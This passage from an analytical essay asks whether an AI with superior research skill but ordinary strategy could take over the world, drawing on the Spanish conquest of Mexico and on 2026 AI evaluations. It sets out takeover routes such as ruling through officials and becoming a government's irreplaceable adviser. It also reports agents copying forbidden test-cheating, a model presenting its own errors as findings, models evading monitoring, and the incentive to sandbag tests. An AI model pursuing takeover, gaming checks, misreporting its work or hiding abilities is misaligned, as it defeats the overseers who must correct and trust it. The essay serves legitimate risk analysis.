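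Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly, and left, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did. He guesses that the other factor was strategic and diplomatic cunning, which the Spanish and Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests. They set their enemies against one another, took rulers hostage, and knew when they could get away with breaking their word.

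Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over without spectacular inventions, and possibly without any new physical technology. This makes a takeover easier to imagine, but it counts against the sixth premise. The AI in the thought experiment has only average cunning, and if Kokotajlo is right, Cortés's weapons would not have been enough for a commander like that.

Historians place more emphasis on allies. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, rejects the idea that a small number of Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest of Mexico would have been impossible without native allies, especially the city-state of Tlaxcala, which had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcaltecs supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, local knowledge and a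 place to retreat to. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards joined the final assault on the Aztec capital alongside 80,000 to 200,000 allies, so the Spaniards were only about 1% of the army.

The historian Camilla Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, gives technology a larger role. Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would have starved or lost without allies, but argues that technology won and kept those allies. The Tlaxcaltecs first fought Cortés, then made peace after he burned more than ten villages. Later, many allies deserted when the Aztecs captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards. By Cortés's account, the allies returned just after another ship had brought powder and crossbows. Townsend considers the ships more important than any weapon, because they could keep bringing reinforcements. Seven ships arrived in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521.

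Townsend also casts doubt on the evidence for Cortés's cunning. Much of what people know about the conquistadors' diplomatic skill comes from their own accounts. Cortés claimed that he arrested the emperor, Moctezuma, a week after reaching the capital and then ruled through him for more than five months. Townsend thinks the arrest more likely happened in April 1520, when a rival Spanish force had landed and Cortés was desperate. Cortés had a legal reason to date it earlier. The Spanish king could annex only lands that had submitted voluntarily or that he had won in a just war, so Cortés needed Moctezuma to have submitted before the Aztecs rebelled.

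This makes Kokotajlo's test with the 500 warriors hard to interpret. The warriors would have had no ships to bring more horses and gunpowder. When the Aztecs captured a cannon, they sank it in the lake because they had neither the expertise nor the ammunition to use it. If the 500 had failed, it might have been because they lacked the rest of Spain's technology rather than Cortés's cunning.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, argued that smallpox and other diseases mattered more than weapons or strategy. In Peru, an epidemic had killed the emperor and most other leaders, and two of his sons had fought a civil war before Pizarro captured the winner. Barnett also pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late 19th century. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but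 changed his mind after reading three long histories. Afonso had no help from plague or civil war, although he was only trying to take ports. Townsend notes that disease in Mexico weakened the Spaniards' allies as well as the Aztecs.

Townsend's account seems stronger for Mexico because it explains when the allies came and went. It is also more favourable to the sixth premise, because if people join the side they expect to win, a leader with a large technological advantage can attract allies with merely competent diplomacy. Kokotajlo's later model is compatible with this. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave after further reading, he describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror can start small, gain allies with each victory, and use them in the next battle. Better weapons help to win the early battles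 that attract the first allies.

A modern inventor would find it harder to win allies in this way. Nobody in Mexico could send an expedition to find out what Spain was or how many more ships it had. Governments today can watch one another by satellite and warn one another within minutes, and anyone asked to join an AI could read about what happened to Tlaxcala after it sided with Spain.

### Governing afterwards

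The Tlaxcaltecs misjudged what the Spaniards would do with their victory. Carballo explains that a dominant Mexican city normally taxed its subjects without trying to control their politics or religion. Spain, however, was beginning to rule its American territories directly. The Tlaxcaltecs kept partial autonomy for the rest of the 16th century, but only by constantly reminding the Spanish crown of their loyalty.

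The Spaniards couldn't have governed Mexico by themselves at first. They didn't speak its languages, so they worked through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour, as one commenter on Kokotajlo's talk points out. Direct control took far longer, and the last native rebellion ended only in 1933. An AI could also govern through existing officials, as long as they obeyed.

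Much of the work of government, such as collecting taxes, paying wages and keeping records, is routine, and a million copies of a competent administrator could do a lot of it. Technology has probably already removed some of the old limits on the size of empires. Another commenter observed that large premodern empires rarely had more than about 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, at around 110 million, split within a generation. If slow communication was part of the reason, an AI would not have that problem.

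Making people obey would be harder. A member of the reading group thought that learning to lead people took decades and that books were little help. He found that 155 government leaders from five countries were 54 on average when they first took office. This is weak evidence, since parties and voters may prefer older candidates, and William Pitt became British prime minister at 24. Still, a ruler needs to know who is plotting and to have enough people willing to carry out orders.

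Automated surveillance could help with the first problem and armed robots with the second. Human rulers have always depended on willing subordinates, but an AI whose machines did all the work might not. Technology could therefore eventually replace political skill almost completely, although the AI would have to govern through people until it had enough machines. An AI that only wanted to stop others from developing stronger technology would need much less political skill from the start.

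### Inventing the missing skills

The best argument for the sixth premise is that an AI able to out-invent humanity could presumably soon improve its own skills in strategy and persuasion, or build a second AI that is better at them.

Whether that would still be a takeover by technology alone depends partly on definitions. If research skill includes the ability to create any other skill on demand, the sixth premise is true but uninformative. A more useful question is what could go wrong while the AI turns research skill into other skills.

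The new AI might have goals of its own, and if it were brilliant at manipulation, an inventor AI with average judgement might not notice being manipulated. The inventor would face much the same problem that people face with AI, and might decide not to take the risk. Improving itself could be safer, but it would still need some assurance that its goals would survive the change.

New social skills also need testing. An AI can check a mathematical proof by itself, but to find out whether it has become more persuasive, it has to try persuading someone. Each trial would take time and could expose the takeover attempt. Historical records and simulated people might reduce the number of trials, but they couldn't fully show how a real government would react to a threat it had never faced.

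An AI with a large enough technological lead might still use it to gain these other skills before anyone noticed. But it would then be superhuman at strategy and persuasion as well as invention, so it would not be taking over through superior technology alone.

### A state, a company or an AI

A state can skip most of these steps because it already has an army and officials, and most of its citizens accept its right to govern. No higher authority can confiscate its inventions. A great power may need only superior technology to take over the world.

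Even so, a state would need to manage its advantage competently. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a project in which the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. It treats gaining a lead in AI and turning that lead into a decisive advantage as separate challenges. The government would also have to avoid war, keep control of its AI and prevent its own officials from using the project to seize power. These tasks require political and organisational skill, and governments have often failed at easier ones. Foreigners also wouldn't accept the government's authority just because its own citizens did.

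A company can own property, hire people and sign contracts, which gets it through the first stage, but it couldn't stop a government from taking over its laboratories. An AI acting alone doesn't even have legal standing, so with the same inventions, it would need other skills far more than a state would.

An AI could make up for this by working through people who already have power. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a conflict between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers, rather than a war between humans and robots. In his scenario, the group with the advisers wins, but by the end the advisers have become the real rulers and use the people who obey them to put down those who don't. In the reading group, he compared this conflict to a third world war.

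The same thing could happen without a war. A government afraid of a rival might adopt an AI's weapons, then its production plans, then its advice on when to use the weapons. Nobody would have to decide to hand over power, but officials who later wanted to overrule the AI might find that they could not defend the country without it. The government would supply the army, territory and legitimacy that the AI lacked. The AI might need only ordinary powers of persuasion, because fear of the rival would already make officials inclined to accept its help.

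The atomic scientists never gained this kind of hold over their government, because they delivered a finished weapon that other people could use. An AI adviser wouldn't gain it either if the government kept engineers who understood the AI's designs, or a second AI able to replace it. But it could if weapons became obsolete every few months and no one else could design the next generation. A government that dismissed the AI would then soon fall behind, and the faster the AI's research, the less time the government would have to find a replacement.

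## Whether an AI strong in research would have those skills too

The AI in the thought experiment out-invents the rest of the world but plans and persuades only as well as a competent professional. No such AI exists, and one may never exist.

### One ability or many

On one view, research ability is general. A good researcher chooses problems, plans months of work, guesses what an experiment will show and convinces colleagues that the result matters. An AI that did all of this better than any scientist would probably also be good at planning a war or winning over a minister. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which gives this view some support. Language models also learn from human writing about politics, war and salesmanship as well as chemistry.

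On the opposing view, each ability depends on separate training, so an AI can be much better at one than another. Developers improve a model largely by having it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This works best when a computer can mark each attempt immediately, as it can with a proof or a program. No computer can reliably mark a plan for overthrowing a government. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s and can still only play chess.

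If the first view is right, a takeover by technology alone is unrealistic, because any AI able to invent decisive weapons would also be a brilliant strategist. If the second is right, there could be a period when AIs make great inventions but are weak at strategy. The main danger in that period would probably come from governments, which could use the inventions with strategies of their own. An AI acting on its own might make a clumsy takeover attempt that failed and alerted everyone to the threat.

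An AI's skills could also rise together but at different speeds. Building new weapons in quantity would probably take years, so if an AI's strategic skill lagged six months behind its research skill, it would catch up while the factories were still under construction. The invention-only AI is therefore realistic only if the lag lasts for years.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, suggests that AI skills rise together, though unevenly. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The six-point gap between its mathematics and software scores is larger than the four-point gap between its overall score and that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. But computers can grade both mathematics and software, so these scores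 are weak evidence about skills that are harder to grade, such as strategy or persuasion.

### Proofs and research judgement

In November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

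The best models still fall short at the everyday work of a small research organisation. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

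One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes is especially relevant to planning. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A commander who made the same kind of mistake might take a fault in his own sensors as a sign that the enemy had left.

Newer models didn't pass either. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. The models failed every task partly because Epoch had already dropped a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right.

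Assessing research proposals is a purer test of judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by an AI, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then rescore the proposals. They kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and about which the researchers felt strongly. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time.

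The sample is small, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points for each model. The researchers' preferences may also be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal stuck to it.

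Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that without a shortcut models could exploit, scores have been falling over time, especially for OpenAI's models. A score reliably below 50% would be odd evidence of poor judgement, because the model would have to tell the proposals apart and prefer the ones researchers disliked. Zvi suggests that the models may have a different research philosophy.

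Other tests of research judgement give mixed results:

- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI research proposals with the work of human researchers. Reviewers generally rated the AI's unusual ideas as weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities, and newer models didn't close the gap. In one case, though, a human paper scored below two AI proposals, and the reviewer guessed that an AI had written it.
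- *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that GPT-4.1, by then an old model, ordered pairs of proposals as a human panel did 80.5% of the time, against 83.1% for individual reviewers. It picked the panel's favourite only 55% of the time, against 70% for people.
- In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), the best general-purpose judging models guessed scientists' preferences about as well as a coin toss. After training on those preferences, a small model got 62% to 69% right in biology and exceeded the level at which scientists agree with one another.

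The last result supports the view that abilities are separate, because a small model learned to judge research without becoming a better researcher. It also suggests that a gap in ability can close quickly once somebody collects the right data. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 already chooses experiments more efficiently than human experts when each experiment returns a score.

### Persuasion and strategy

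Some of the clearest comparisons between AI and human persuaders used models that are now old. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either a person or GPT-4 online. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant they were debating, such as age and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64% of the time, not counting ties. Without them, it was about as persuasive as a person.

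In another 2025 experiment, by Schoenegger and colleagues, 1,242 people took a quiz while a chat partner tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Participants followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advice about 68% of the time, and followed the advice of human persuaders, who earned a bonus for succeeding, about 60% of the time. In both experiments, AI was already slightly more persuasive than ordinary people in short conversations, but participants had little to lose by changing their minds. Persuading a general to hand over an army is much harder, and an 8-point advantage in a quiz is too small to suggest that an AI could do it.

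It seems to Zvi that persuasion improved little in 2026 compared with other AI skills. He guesses that models have already learned the simple techniques that work in one conversation, and that AI companies are deliberately not training them to go further. If he is right, a developer or an AI that wanted better persuasion could try to train for it.

AI can be a strong strategist in games. Meta's 2022 program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and often betray each other. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. But Cicero got its strategy from a separate planning program and used a language model mainly to talk. Its success shows that engineers can combine strategy and conversation in one system, but doesn't show that an AI good at one would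 also be good at the other.

General models can now reason about conflict by themselves. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises in which three models played against one another. The models bluffed and tried to work out their rivals' intentions, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. No people played, so the results can't show whether the models would outwit a human government. Using nuclear weapons that often doesn't look like good strategy, though models may be less cautious in a game than in a real war.

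Models have improved fastest at games with clear scores. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of attempts at the basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and 99.9% when OpenAI's own software helped it keep track of its earlier reasoning. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

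ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence for the view that abilities are general, because players can't prepare for its particular games. But the rules of a game stay fixed while the player learns them, whereas a rival government can change its plans as soon as it notices someone studying them.

### Hacking

Cybersecurity is the skill in which AI is closest to superhuman. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and expected that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A typical attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute tested the OpenAI models without the safeguards in their public versions, and it didn't give a human team the same test.

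OpenAI's assessment is consistent with this. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes the company as rating GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for its ability to improve AI.

An AI this good at hacking already differs from the AI in the thought experiment, because it might steal money or copy itself to other computers without first selling an invention. The skill probably came early because a hack either works or doesn't, so developers can reward success automatically. Other skills needed for a takeover are likely to arrive alongside research ability too if computers can grade them.

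### Running long projects and businesses

Most of what a takeover requires is ordinary work over a long period. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on this kind of work with 240 real freelance projects, including product design, game development and data analysis. To pass a project, the AI's work must be at least as good as what a professional delivered, and human judges must decide that a reasonable client would accept it. Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that the best AI agent passed 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Fable 5 and two other 2026 models have since beaten every earlier score, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

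Two small experiments from 2025 show how much resistance from other people matters in business. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine whose customers never haggled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. The model's worst run, however, ended with less than its starting $500. Anthropic then let a newer Claude model run a real shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked the model into giving discounts.

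Models have improved a lot since then. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year with no more than 20 minutes of human work a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sellers, which it compiled from the public agendas of 201 local governments. That is more initiative than many employees would show, but the main test of its business skill is whether anyone pays for the newsletter.

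Large engineering projects may suit AI better. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 subordinate AI agents for eight days and built a working operating system from scratch. This was a single demonstration by the company that sells the model, with no human team for comparison. But a person would struggle to manage 1,000 programmers around the clock for a week, so the experiment suggests that AI may soon be very good at organising work, at least when all the workers are AIs and a computer can test the product.

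### Cooperation among AIs

The agents that built the operating system were doing a task their developer had given them, but a takeover would require agents to cooperate on something their developers had forbidden. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) covers a small part of this problem, which is whether forbidden behaviour spreads from one agent to another.

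Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed several tests, but one test was faulty, and only a program that cheated could pass it. The instructions forbade cheating. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. In most experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
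| --- | --- |
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after review by an AI that rejected nearly all cheats | 34% |

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but reached only 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rule.

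Vaid's results show imitation, which falls well short of coordination. The agents had no common goal, didn't divide up the work and had no plan to keep secret. Many may have copied the cheat because it was the only passing program they had seen. But the results do show that testing an AI by itself can miss how it behaves in a group. An agent that rarely cheats alone may do so after seeing one bad example, even if no agent organises it.

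The experiments also show how a conspiracy of AIs could fail. In one, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced that to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. An AI planning a takeover would have to rely on its copies not to report it, and using a mixture of models from different companies would be especially risky for it.

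### Whether the gaps are closing

Some gaps are closing quickly. Fable 5.1 met 65% of Epoch's requirements in October, and Fable 5.2 met 82% in November. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics benchmark, up from its predecessor's 27.6%, and improved even on tasks it had never practised. At that pace, an AI's skill in strategy might lag behind its skill in research by only months.

OpenAI's models are a counterexample. GPT-6.2 Astra was much better overall than GPT-6 Astra, but it scored 65% on Epoch's tasks, no better than GPT-6 Astra had a month earlier. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes it as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what its user wants. This is one writer's verdict, though he reports that most users were unhappy with the model too. Two companies' models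 were roughly equal on the main benchmarks but got very different results on practical work, which suggests that good judgement doesn't come automatically with research ability and depends partly on training.

Strategy against a real opponent may be the hardest skill to train. Developers can collect thousands of scientists' opinions on research proposals, but they have no comparable set of AI takeovers to use as training data. Practice in simulated wars would help only as far as the simulated opponents resembled real ones.

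None of these tests requires an AI to combine its skills while people try to stop it. An AI could also pass a test repeatedly and still fail often enough to matter in a takeover. One that failed one time in five would have about a 7% chance of breaking into the institute's network 12 times in a row. A failed attempt costs a few hundred dollars in the test, but it might alert every government in a takeover. Each skill would also depend on the others. For example, a convincing lie to a minister would be useless if the hacking it was meant to hide had already been discovered.

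But test scores may also understate an AI's abilities. The AI Security Institute described its results as a minimum. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. An AI that was good at strategy and wanted power would have a reason to do badly on strategy tests. Low scores are therefore less reassuring for deception or planning against people than for skills an AI has no reason to hide, such as designing a clear chart.
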